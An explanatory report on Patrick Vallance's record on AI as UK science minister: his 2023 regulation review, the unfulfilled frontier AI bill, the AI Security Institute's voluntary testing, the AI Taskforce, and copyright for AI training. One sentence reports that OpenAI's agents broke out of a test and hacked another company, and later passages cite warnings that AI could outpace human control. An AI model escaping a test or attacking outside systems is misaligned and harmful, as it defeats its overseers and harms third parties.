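# Patrick Vallance as UK science minister: his record on AI, 2024 to 2026

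## Vallance's offices and his 2023 review of technology regulation

Patrick Vallance, Lord Vallance of Balham, is a British physician and former head of research at a drug company who served as the UK's science minister from July 2024 to July 2026. Other ministers were responsible for artificial intelligence (AI) throughout that time, but Vallance often answered for the government on AI in the House of Lords and oversaw the body that distributes most public research money. Since 24 July 2026 he has chaired the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, a unit that directs the government's AI strategy. In 2023, before he held any of these posts, he set out his views on regulating new technology as a scientific adviser, in a published review for a Conservative Chancellor.

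### Career and offices

Vallance was a consultant physician in the National Health Service and a professor of medicine at University College London before he went into industry. According to his official UK Government biography, *Lord Vallance*, he joined the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in May 2006 as head of drug discovery and ran all its research and development from 2012 to 2017. In April 2018 he began five years as Government Chief Scientific Adviser, bringing scientific evidence to the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The public came to know him through the televised Covid-19 briefings.

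On 5 July 2024, the day after Labour won the general election, Vallance became a minister of state, the middle rank of UK minister, at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). He took a seat in the House of Lords to serve. On 6 September 2025 he added a second post at the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, where he was responsible for nuclear power. He announced his resignation on 20 July 2026, as Andy Burnham took over from Keir Starmer as Prime Minister. Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle* (2026) quotes his statement, which gave "personal reasons" and offered to go on helping the new government "in a non-ministerial capacity". The biography dates the end of his ministerial office to 22 July. His successor as science minister, Chris McDonald, started on 21 July, according to the UK Government's page for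 the new post, *Minister of State (Minister for Science, Innovation and Investment)*.

The UK Government announced the AI Taskforce four days after the resignation statement. Its press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, described Vallance as "best known for his leadership of the Vaccines Taskforce", the unit that bought the UK's Covid-19 vaccines, and credited him with delivering the vaccination programme. Markson (2026), in *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*, likewise wrote that he "spearheaded" it. Both accounts give him too much credit. Vallance pressed for such a unit in the spring of 2020 and helped to lead it at its launch that April, but the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, who reported to the then Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, chaired it from May to December 2020, when it signed most of its contracts. The National Health Service ran the vaccinations.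 The distinction matters mainly because ministers presented the AI Taskforce as a successor to the Vaccines Taskforce.

### Who held the AI brief

At DSIT, the secretary of state, who heads the department and sits in the Cabinet, had the final say on AI. Peter Kyle held that office from July 2024 and Liz Kendall from September 2025. A junior minister in the House of Commons handled AI from day to day, Feryal Clark under Kyle and Kanishka Narayan under Kendall. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* dates Narayan's time at DSIT from 7 September 2025 to 20 July 2026. Vallance outranked both junior ministers, but they did not work for him.

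The UK Government's *Minister of State for Science, Research and Innovation* lists twelve duties for Vallance in 2024 to 2025, including the research system at home and abroad, life sciences, quantum technology, semiconductors, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. AI is not on the list. The closest entry is the Regulatory Innovation Office, a small body that helps regulators cope with new technologies. Vallance told MPs in February 2025 that the office pays for training, spreads good practice and has one strand of work on AI in healthcare, while existing regulators still decide what to permit. He therefore had some influence over how regulators approached AI in healthcare and over funding for the science behind AI, but others decided general AI policy, including any legislation on AI.

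Much of what he said about AI as a minister therefore concerned other people's decisions. Under collective responsibility, ministers may argue freely in private until the government decides a question, but must then defend the decision in public or resign. In the Lords, peers address their questions to the government as a whole, and the minister who replies often works from a text that officials drafted to fit a policy made elsewhere. Vallance's statements to the Lords about the government's plans for AI are good evidence of its position on that day but poor evidence of what he would have chosen.

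The 2023 review reveals more of his own thinking, since an adviser has no policy to defend, although the Chancellor had set the question. His remarks to committees fall in between, because a single hearing can contain both the government's position and his own views. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records Vallance's appearance before MPs on 11 February 2025. Asked about the AI bill that the government had promised, he kept to the agreed line and declined to give a timetable. Asked more loosely about emerging technology, he seems to have given his own view. He mentioned that as chair of the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering he had just awarded it to seven people for "modern machine learning", a phrase he preferred to "AI". He warned that the catch-all term brings a "generic AI anxiety" that makes no sense for narrow models built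 to do one thing.

He opened the same hearing by comparing his two jobs. He said the chief scientific adviser deals in "science for policy", ensuring that decisions across government rest on good evidence, while a science minister deals in "policy for science" and has to make the decisions. He called the minister's job "the other end of the spectrum" and repeated someone's remark that he could not advise himself. In 2023 he could make recommendations and leave the cost, timing and political disputes to ministers. From 2024 he was a minister himself, though he seldom made the decisions on AI.

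### The review: when to regulate a new technology

Jeremy Hunt, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, commissioned the Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review in the Autumn Statement of 2022. He asked Vallance to find regulatory changes that would attract investment and help UK firms grow, in sectors with high potential for both. Vallance worked sector by sector with people from industry. On digital technologies, he worked with Priya Lakhani, the founder of an education software company, and Matt Clifford, an investor in start-ups, and they consulted firms, regulators and academics. The review also covered green industries, life sciences, the creative industries and advanced manufacturing. Vallance led only the early part. Angela McLean, his successor as chief scientific adviser, finished the review, as the UK Government (2023) noted in its response to her closing report.

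Vallance set out his general argument in a letter to Hunt of 17 February 2023, the *Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023). It begins by arguing that new products fall under several regulators, which do not coordinate. Technology changes faster than the rules, and regulators cannot match private salaries for data scientists, so they risk regulating "in the dark". Regulators also gain little by approving something new and useful, and have a strong incentive to reduce risk a little further.

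Vallance drew two principles from this that recur in his later remarks on AI. The first is to regulate the application of a technology, where possible, instead of the technology itself. For example, a rule would cover the use of AI to diagnose patients but not the underlying method. The second is that regulators should concentrate on applications that are close to market, where a clear framework helps firms sell safely, because rules that come too early can harm a young technology.

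Vallance proposed regulating a technology in three stages. While it is emerging, the UK should stay flexible and be willing to differ from other countries, which gives it a chance to shape the standards that others adopt. As the technology grows, regulators should run experiments and learn from them. Once it is established, the UK should seek common international rules so that its firms can sell abroad. He still reasoned this way in 2025, when the Commons committee asked whether British and European AI rules would diverge. He replied that countries generally differ at first, while they work out where to go, and then need to harmonise quite quickly.

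The sequence suits a drone or a satellite launcher, which has a recognisable use and takes years to reach customers, but it suits a general-purpose AI model less well. Such a model has no single application and may go from laboratory to millions of users within months, so the early stage, when regulators are supposed to hold back, almost coincides with the late one, when they should have rules ready. Vallance recognised that speed was a difficulty. He wrote in his letter that slow regulators can undermine trust in new approaches as well as delay them, and by 2025 he was telling MPs that over-regulation kills fast-moving technologies but that "if you miss it, you have a problem as well". The 2023 review makes no exception to regulation by use for the most capable models, but he later accepted one as government policy.

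Vallance's report on digital technologies, *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, followed in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. It is blunter than the letter about when to regulate. Vallance wrote that industry clearly saw "a greater risk from regulating too early" where digital technologies are still emerging. He repeated the warning near the end, again attributing it to industry. The recommendation Vallance based on this warning was milder: government and regulators should keep talking to companies about safety, risk and benefit, and should quickly acquire the expertise to shape rules "at the right time". Quoting the warning as Vallance's own finding leaves out its source, although he plainly gave industry's opinion a good deal of weight.

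The review team also relied on conversations with industry when it concluded that the UK had 12 to 24 months to become one of the best places in the world to found companies that build foundational AI. Firms that want light rules soon have a stake in that estimate, and the report offers no independent one.

### What he recommended, and what ministers accepted

The first recommendation was a regulatory sandbox for AI, to open within six months. A sandbox lets firms try products on real customers for a limited period, under close supervision, with some rules relaxed and no risk of fines. In his letter, Vallance credited the sandbox of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, with helping the UK to lead in financial technology. Unlike that one, the new sandbox would bring several regulators together. A company with an AI medical device, for instance, may need answers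 from both a medicines regulator and a data protection regulator. The participating regulators would commit to a joint decision at the end of each trial. Vallance thought the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a standing group of four regulators, could convene the sandbox. He asked for money to hire specialists and suggested starting with medical devices and generative AI, which produces text or images.

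A second recommendation, on copyright and AI training, led to a much longer dispute. The others covered subjects including public data, drones and satellites. In its reply, *HM Government Response to Sir Patrick Vallance's Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), the Conservative government accepted every recommendation, but it promised less than full acceptance in several of its individual answers.

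| What Vallance recommended | What the government answered in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| A sandbox for AI, shared by several regulators, within six months | Immediate talks with regulators, details to follow with a white paper on AI, no opening date |
| Wider access for industry to public data, beginning with a competition for ideas | A catalogue of public sector data for officials by 2025, and a study of opening it to industry |
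| A Future of Transport Bill, covering self-driving vehicles, in the session starting that autumn | Legislation "when parliamentary time allows" |
| New guidance on who is responsible for personal data when a firm sells AI as a service | Agreement in principle, with the decision left to the data protection regulator |
| Variable limits on satellite operators' liability by June 2023 | A consultation in June 2023, with the change intended for early 2024 |
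| A public interest defence for security researchers under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 | A Home Office programme to consider "the merits and potential risks" |

The government's response to the review made Vallance's advice on timing stronger than he had written it. It listed as a recommendation that government "should avoid regulating emerging digital technologies too early", and agreed. The report attributes that view to industry, and Vallance's own advice begins in the next sentence. The error helped recast the review, which also called for more capable regulators, as simply an argument for waiting.

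The report treats safety mostly as something for regulators to weigh against lost innovation. None of its recommendations deals with testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, or with the companies that build them. This was normal for a growth review in early 2023. Within months the same government had started a Foundation Model Taskforce to do AI safety research, with £100 million and the entrepreneur Ian Hogarth as chair. The UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* says that ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce.

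### The end of DSIT and the AI Taskforce

Burnham abolished DSIT in his first days as Prime Minister. The UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes* says that technology and innovation are the foundation of all future industry and public services, and so fit poorly in a department of their own. Science went to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's online services, went to the culture department. AI strategy, the use of AI across the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, moved to the centre of government.

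Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called this a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, she argued that DSIT could handle AI together with other new technologies and the government's own digital services, and that it had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up. Narayan, now Minister for AI, works across two departments, and neither has the Government Digital Service. Dunlop also doubted that being at the centre of government brings much power over other departments, since the digital service had struggled to change them when it was in the Cabinet Office. The early signs gave her some support. Two weeks after the announcement, the Commons science committee was still asking ministers who held which portfolio and where DSIT's civil servants would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being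 missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*.

The AI Taskforce, part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, is responsible for directing and carrying out the government's AI strategy and for spreading the use of AI through public services. Narayan leads the Taskforce and attends Cabinet. The Taskforce reports to him and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, who heads the civil service. Vallance chairs it and reports directly to Burnham, the Prime Minister, but the staff do not take instructions through him, so how much he can decide probably depends on how often Burnham asks him. He is no longer a minister and does not answer to Parliament for AI policy. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company, the Commons science committee asked Narayan in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments from AI companies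 were still enough.

The AI Taskforce's senior official is Ollie Ilott, whose appointment Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August. Ilott was a founding director of the AI Security Institute and had been DSIT's interim director general for AI, so there is some continuity below the ministers. In September the Taskforce gained a security adviser, Jade Leung, who was stepping down as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) included statements from Burnham and Narayan but not Vallance.

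He appears to have said little in public as chair. In July he spoke of the "immense" potential to transform public services, drive growth and improve lives, and promised to deliver on it, a message close in spirit to the 2023 review. The Prime Minister's emphasis has since shifted towards danger. On 30 November 2026 Burnham warned of AI systems that could build themselves without human control, called for international guardrails, and created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), mentions neither Vallance nor the Taskforce, and leaves open how the Taskforce and the new committee will divide the work.

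## The promised AI bill and the AI Security Institute

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Vallance defended the promise in the House of Lords, and for much of 2025 he told peers that a public consultation on a bill was coming. When he resigned in July 2026, the government had published neither the consultation nor the bill. The AI Security Institute, which the bill would have written into law, continued to test models with the companies' consent and without legal powers.

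### Regulation by use, with an exception

Vallance set out the government's approach most fully on 29 April 2025, when he answered Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who had just published a report calling for one AI law across the whole economy. Vallance said that existing regulators would govern AI in their own fields. The medicines regulator, for example, would deal with AI in medical devices. An assurance industry would develop tools to check that AI systems work as their sellers claim. New legislation would cover only the most advanced models, whose effects cross every regulator's field (Hansard, 2025).

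Regulating AI according to its use was already a principle of Vallance's 2023 review. This approach relies on regulators knowing their own sectors, and it works only if they also understand AI. Vallance admitted that many did not yet understand it well enough. The Regulatory Innovation Office, which DSIT launched in 2024, was part of his answer. It pays for training and funds regulators' experiments through a Regulators' Pioneer Fund. Vallance also pointed to extra money for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and said that ministers had encouraged regulators to bid for AI funding in the spending review.

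This support was modest. In January 2026 the government wrote to 19 regulators asking each to publish a plan for safe innovation with AI. A minister later told peers that the funding supports, for example, an AI tool that the medicines regulator is building to analyse how drugs interact in heart patients. The tool may well speed up the regulator's work, but using AI to assess a drug is a different skill from assessing someone else's AI product.

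Vallance said less about assurance, the checking of AI systems. He expected the market for it to grow, and small British companies to grow with it. Lord Lansley, a Conservative, asked whether ministers would use a product safety bill then before Parliament to impose requirements based on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Vallance replied that standards were critical and would be part of the assurance tools, but he did not say whether anyone would have to use them.

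Only the exception for advanced models needed a new law. In January 2025, in a debate reported in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Vallance said the government would place "binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models". On 10 February, Lord Patel asked him which areas other laws left uncovered. Vallance answered that existing regulators and a data bill dealt with the rest, "leaving frontier model control as the unregulated area" (Hansard, 2025). Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, so no single regulator is responsible for them.

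The next day he gave MPs two reasons for caution. One was his warning that over-regulation kills a fast-moving technology. The other, recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Science Minister* (2025), was that it is "pretty pointless ending up with completely bespoke regulation in one country", because AI is a global business. Neither is an argument against having a law, and he did not use them as one, but the second made it easy to wait. The European Union had already passed a general AI Act, while President Trump had just repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI, so the UK's two most important partners were diverging and had no common position for it to join.

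### The bill from February to July 2025

At that hearing Vallance told MPs that there was "no Bill at the moment", only discussions about what one might look like. He committed the government to a consultation and to legislation, but gave no dates. He said the bill would be "limited to frontier AI work" and that, as part of the process, the institute would be established by an Act of Parliament.

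On 29 April he said the consultation would open later that year, and on 5 June he still hoped for it by the end of the year. After that the wording became vaguer. In a written answer of 23 June, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said the government was "developing legislative proposals" on advanced AI and would consult "in due course". On 2 July, in reply to a question put on 18 June about the date of the consultation, he said the government was "looking at the case for legislation" to deliver its manifesto commitment (also on Parallel Parliament). The later wording promises less, though officials draft such answers and a change of phrase over nine days may mean little.

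On 21 July Holmes asked again about the consultation. Vallance said the government was still preparing it and that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He also seemed to describe a larger bill than he had in February. He said ministers were now looking at "an AI Bill that would go across" and spoke of "a more widespread AI Bill".

Those phrases are weaker evidence for the general law that Holmes wanted than they seem, because Vallance had used similar language in April about a narrow bill. He told peers then that consulting on the newest models would be "cross-cutting" work, since such models "cut right the way across other areas". The same afternoon, he ruled out covering anything that existing regulators could handle. A bill about frontier models alone could therefore "go across" in his sense.

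One July exchange suggests that ministers may have begun to consider adding other subjects to the bill. Holmes had asked about the use of AI in hiring, which has little to do with frontier models, and Vallance replied that some aspects of AI "need to be looked at across AI generally". He gave this as the reason for consulting. But ministers published no text that could confirm a change in the bill's scope, and Vallance did not withdraw the limits he had set in April, so the scope may not have changed.

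### Objections in the Lords

Holmes's example of hiring exposed a weakness in regulating AI by its use. An AI system may reject job applicants who never learn that the employer used one, and no regulator is responsible for recruitment. Vallance replied that regulators were coordinating their work and that departments were studying the effect of AI on jobs, which is a separate matter from how employers choose between applicants. He gave a better reply in his written answer of June, where he said that equality and data protection law already apply to AI. But applicants can rely on those laws only after discovering that software played a part in the decision, and Holmes's complaint was that they do not find out.

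Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, thought the government was too slow. He quoted Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state, who had said in February that criminals and state-sponsored hackers were using AI to cause "real, tangible harms, happening right now". Vallance agreed that the matter was urgent. He cited the Online Safety Act, the Data (Use and Access) Act and the Crime and Policing Bill as proof that the government was acting, and said that a broader AI bill needed "due consideration". Those three measures deal with particular harms and uses of data, and none of them requires a developer to let anyone test a frontier model.

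Vallance's warning about haste also applies more to a bill than to a consultation. A consultation paper binds nobody, and governments consult to find their mistakes before they legislate. The danger of getting the law wrong was a good reason to consult widely and for a long time, but a poor reason to delay starting the consultation.

On 3 July, more than 150 European businesses wrote to the European Commission asking it to pause the AI Act, which they considered rigid and complex. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives, asked whether Labour still wanted to stay close to EU rules. Vallance said that the UK was taking a different approach, through existing regulators "rather than having everything in one place", and that the EU wanted to change parts of its Act. He said that if the UK took its time, it "could end up having the best regulation in this area".

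This argument has some merit, because a country that legislates second can see which of its neighbour's rules cause trouble. But Vallance did not answer the question about alignment, and waiting has a drawback. Camrose himself had complained in April that businesses could not plan without knowing the bill's scope, timing and purpose, and Vallance had told him the scope but not when the bill would come.

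### From the missing consultation to the AI Growth Lab

Holmes asked again on 17 November 2025 for the dates of the consultation and the bill (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). This time Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister, replied instead of Vallance. The government had not launched a consultation by the end of the year. The King's Speech of May 2026, which listed the government's planned bills, did not include an AI bill.

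Holmes secured a short debate on 4 June 2026 on the case for a general AI law (Hansard, 2026). A fuller transcript on Westminster Brief, a parliamentary monitoring service, shows how little remained of the original plan, which Clement-Jones called "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". A Labour peer objected that regulating AI where people use it ignores dangers that arise during a model's development. The peer gave the example of Claude Mythos, which its developer, Anthropic, had withheld from general release because of its abilities.

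A minister other than Vallance replied, repeating that regulators should govern most AI at the point of use. When a Conservative peer asked why the government had changed its mind about legislating, she said that AI has many applications and that regulators understand their sectors. Vallance had made the same argument in 2025 for why most AI needed no new law, but he had treated frontier models as an exception. Her answer did not explain why the government had given up that exception.

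The King's Speech did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let firms test new products in regulatory sandboxes. The bill follows Liz Kendall's October 2025 proposal for an AI Growth Lab, a set of sandboxes in which the government could temporarily suspend or adjust particular legal requirements. The Growth Lab kept the main ideas of the AI sandbox that Vallance had recommended in 2023: supervised trials on real users and an arrangement spanning several regulators.

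The Growth Lab plan went further than Vallance's version because it included proposed powers to set aside the law itself. His version relied on agreement among regulators, who can relax their own rules but not an Act of Parliament. The minister in the June debate explained that existing statutes assume a human is present in a vehicle or aboard a ship, so a company with an autonomous one may have no lawful way to try it. Clement-Jones was alarmed that a successful trial could lead ministers to disapply a law permanently without a new Act. Both sides have a point in this dispute over how much Parliament should control. The Growth Lab is a way of loosening rules on particular uses of AI, and it places no duty on the developers of frontier models.

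### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot do

The institute began in 2023 under the Conservatives. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, try to break the safeguards that companies build into them, and research ways to make AI reliable. Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister for AI, said in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the institute gathers evidence for government decisions and suggests improvements to companies. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models.

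Vallance told MPs in February 2025 that the institute had found problems which companies then worked to fix, and that the large developers wanted to work with it, but he gave no examples. The minister in the June 2026 debate was slightly more specific, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who sits in the Lords without a party, gave better evidence of the institute's standing. He said that when Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing.

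The AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Kyle announced the new name on 14 February, three days after Vallance's hearing, and said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The new name caused some confusion. In July Camrose asked Vallance whether the institute would now also deal with energy security, and Vallance told him that another body did that.

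The change of name did not alter the institute's legal position. It has always been a unit inside a government department, so companies can refuse to give it a model and ministers can close it without asking Parliament. The statutory footing Vallance promised would have prevented ministers from closing it this way, but would not necessarily have required companies to provide their models. In February 2025 Jon Pearce, a Labour MP, asked him whether the bill would strengthen testing before release. Vallance said the institute had "a big role to play" and stressed that companies were willing to cooperate, but did not say that they would have to.

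Viscount Colville of Culross questioned that reliance on goodwill in the Lords on 21 July 2025. He said major AI companies had agreed to release a safety card with every frontier model, setting out who had tested the model and how. Google had nonetheless released Gemini 2.5 in March without one. He asked whether such cases strengthened the argument for putting safety testing on a statutory basis.

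Colville got some details wrong. He placed the agreement at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, but the companies made their public commitments on transparency at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and those commitments did not require a card on the day of release. Google described the March version as experimental and published a card about three weeks later. Still, people had begun using the model before they could read how Google had tested it, and no British authority could have required Google to publish the card sooner.

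Vallance replied that safety was very important and that the government had formed the institute for this reason. He said it was testing models, helping companies to fix weaknesses and working with similar bodies abroad. This was true, but it described what happens when companies cooperate, and Colville had asked what should happen when one breaks a voluntary commitment. Vallance did not mention the statutory footing that he had promised five months earlier. He may have felt unable to pre-empt a consultation that other ministers controlled, but he could have repeated existing policy. He often answered doubts about regulation by praising the institute, and had done so twice in April, when peers asked why the UK had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

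Tarassenko tried to make the institute an independent statutory body through a private member's bill, but it was not drawn in the ballot that decides which such bills get time for debate. He warned that a future government with different views could close the institute overnight or change its purpose. Within two months Burnham had moved it from DSIT to the Cabinet Office. Nothing suggests that Burnham meant to harm the institute, and the move brought it closer to the Prime Minister, but he could make that decision alone because no Act prevented it.

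### Government statements since July 2026

Ministers have left open the possibility of a law without promising one. Narayan (2026) wrote on 23 September to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Narayan was more dismissive at the Labour conference that month, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026). He reasoned that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model.

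That argument fails. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese consulted, said that Narayan was overstating the law: a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban. Buyers said that, apart from general emergency powers and rules for sectors such as finance, the UK had "nothing framed specifically at frontier models". The government is also working to end the shortage of data centres, and capacity is expected to at least double between 2024 and 2030. The leading models come from abroad, so obstacles to training them in Britain do little to protect the British people who use them.

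Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reached a different conclusion from Narayan. Its *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, found ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models for testing, make companies report incidents, or stop a release. The committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when it and a company disagree about a danger. The committee recommended targeted laws and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

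The institute was by then more worried. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) became public the next day. Burnham read passages from it to MPs, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduced them. In these passages, the directors said AI companies were using AI to build their next models. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

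Burnham responded with four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. That is close to the compulsory testing Colville had asked about, but Burnham has so far only asked companies to cooperate. The Prime Minister's Office announced that he was offering companies the institute's help in evaluating their models. The only bill the office promised to pass, on cyber security, would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

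## Copyright and the training of AI models

In a review published in 2023, Vallance advised the Conservative government to let AI developers mine copyright works for any purpose. Two years later, as a minister, he defended a proposal that gave creators more say than his review had recommended. The government dropped that proposal too in March 2026, and the law on AI training has not changed since his review.

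### What copyright law allows

Companies train large AI models on billions of texts, images and recordings, many of which they collect from the web with programs called crawlers. Training requires copying these works. A developer downloads each work, converts it into numbers and runs it through the model, adjusting the model slightly each time. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who copies a work in the UK needs the rights holder's permission, normally a licence, unless the law makes an exception.

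Two narrow exceptions to UK copyright are relevant to AI training. One, introduced in 2014, allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large numbers of works, but only for non-commercial research. The other allows temporary copies, such as those a web browser makes, but only if the copy has no economic importance of its own. A company that downloads works in the UK to train a commercial model will therefore usually infringe copyright unless it has a licence, as the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. But UK copyright law governs only copying that happens in the UK. Large developers told the government that they train their main models elsewhere, usually in the United States, where they rely on a defence called fair use.

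The political dispute is about whether to widen the data mining exception to cover commercial AI. The Conservatives tried first, deciding in 2022 on a broad exception that rights holders could not opt out of, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024). Reed Smith's *UK government launches consultation on AI and copyright* reports that they abandoned it after heavy lobbying from the creative industries.

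### Vallance's advice and the failed code of practice

Vallance revived the idea in March 2023. In the headline of his recommendation he asked only for "a clear policy position" on intellectual property and generative AI, but in the explanation beneath it he wrote that if ministers wanted an innovative AI industry, they should enable the mining of text, data and images, and find ways to allow it "for any purpose", including on publicly available works under copyright. Rights holders would enforce their copyright against what a model produced. A developer could train on a novel without the novelist's permission, but could not sell an output that reproduced a chapter.

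Vallance also proposed a code of practice, labels on images that AI had made or altered, and watermarks to help with attribution. He wanted the Intellectual Property Office to give AI firms clearer guidance on their legal duties and to gather intelligence on systematic infringement. He did not propose a right to opt out of training, or payment for it. He wrote that the creative industries and the technology sector should grow in partnership, but did not say how creators would share in the gains.

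The Conservative government accepted the recommendation but changed its substance. It promised that the Intellectual Property Office would produce a code of practice by the summer, with help from a group of AI firms and rights holders. It said a developer that signed up to the code could expect rights holders to offer it "a reasonable licence". Developers would therefore still have needed permission, which Vallance's approach would have made unnecessary.

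Ministers added that they might legislate if the two sides could not agree. The two sides did not agree, and in February 2024 the government announced that the group would not produce a code. The government passed no law on the subject before losing the election that July. Vallance had left his post as adviser before most of this happened.

### The consultation of December 2024

Labour reopened the question on 17 December 2024 with a ten-week consultation, which Peter Kyle presented to Parliament. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) aimed to give rights holders control over the use of their works in AI and the ability to charge for it, to give developers lawful access to large amounts of good material, and to increase transparency about which works developers use. It offered four options, numbered 0 to 3.

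| Option | What it would change | Respondents who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law alone | Nothing | 10% |
| 1. Strengthen copyright | Developers would need a licence in every case, even for models trained abroad and offered in the UK | 81% |
| 2. A broad exception for data mining | Developers could train for any purpose without permission, with few or no restrictions | Very few |
| 3. An exception with rights reservation | Developers could train without permission unless the rights holder had opted out | 3% |

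The government preferred option 3, rights reservation, which resembled EU law. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to unless the rights holder had opted out in a form that software can read, in which case they would need a licence. The government said it would not introduce this copyright exception without measures to make opting out easy and developers more transparent.

Vallance's 2023 advice had been closer to option 2. Matt Clifford, who had worked with him on the review, was by now advising Labour. In January 2025, Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan urged ministers to make the UK's rules on data mining at least as competitive as the EU's, Pinsent Masons reported.

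Creators with few resources can struggle to enforce their rights under existing law. Suppose a photographer who works alone posts pictures on a personal website. The photographer does not have to do anything to keep the right to refuse permission. A company that downloads the pictures in the UK to train a commercial image generator needs a licence, and the photographer can sue if it does not get one. But the photographer will probably never find out, because no British law requires developers to list the works they used. If the company made its copies in the United States, the photographer would have to sue under American law. Viscount Colville told the Lords that the New York Times had spent $7.6 million in the first nine months of its case against OpenAI and Microsoft.

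Under rights reservation, the company could use the pictures unless the photographer had opted out. The most common way to opt out is to put a file called robots.txt on a website to ask crawlers to stay away. The consultation paper acknowledged that the file applies to a whole site, not to single pictures, and does not let an owner allow search engines to index the site while refusing AI training. The photographer also cannot control the file on a client's website, where copies of the same pictures may appear. A notice embedded in each image would travel with it, but developers do not consistently respect such notices.

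A large picture library might manage to opt out, though even libraries told the government that opting out whole catalogues was hard. An individual photographer could easily forget to opt out and so lose the right to refuse. In return, transparency rules might for the first time show the photographer which developers had used the pictures, and so whom to ask for a fee. Neither the opt-out nor the exception would affect training in other countries.

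### Vallance and the Kidron amendments

Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits without a party, proposed a different solution through amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt mainly with other uses of data and was already before the Lords. The amendments would have made operators of crawlers and AI models comply with British copyright law if they sold their products in the UK, wherever they did the training. Operators would have had to identify their crawlers, state what they were for, and let creators find out what the crawlers had taken. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, would have enforced these duties, and copyright owners could also have gone to court. Ministers would have had six months to make the regulations and 18 months to report on technical ways of preventing unauthorised scraping, according to HSF Kramer's *Data Use and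 Access Bill amendments could require transparency from webcrawlers* (2025).

Vallance answered for the government in a debate on 28 January 2025 (Hansard, *Report (2nd Day)*, 2025). He agreed with Kidron about transparency, which he said was lacking, but thought it premature to legislate while the consultation was open. He objected that crawling is not the only way developers obtain material, and that detailed rules might burden small firms and soon go out of date.

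Vallance's main argument was that other countries had looser or unsettled rules. Japan and Singapore place few limits on data mining, he said, and American courts had yet to settle the matter. Even if Britain adopted the strictest copyright law in the world, he argued, developers would go on using British works abroad, and "models developed in other countries would no longer be available here". It is hard to dispute that developers would go on using the works abroad, but his claim that models would be unavailable in Britain was too strong. The government's own 2026 report treats the withdrawal of some models as a risk, alongside the possibility that other developers would pay for licences.

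Kidron replied that a consultation with a preferred option was not an open one. She also rejected the word "premature", because she was asking the government to enforce a property right that already existed. Lady Butler-Sloss, a former judge, said that nobody had spoken in support of the government and that she could not remember this happening before. The Conservative front bench declined to back the amendments and Kidron expected to lose, but she won by 145 votes to 126.

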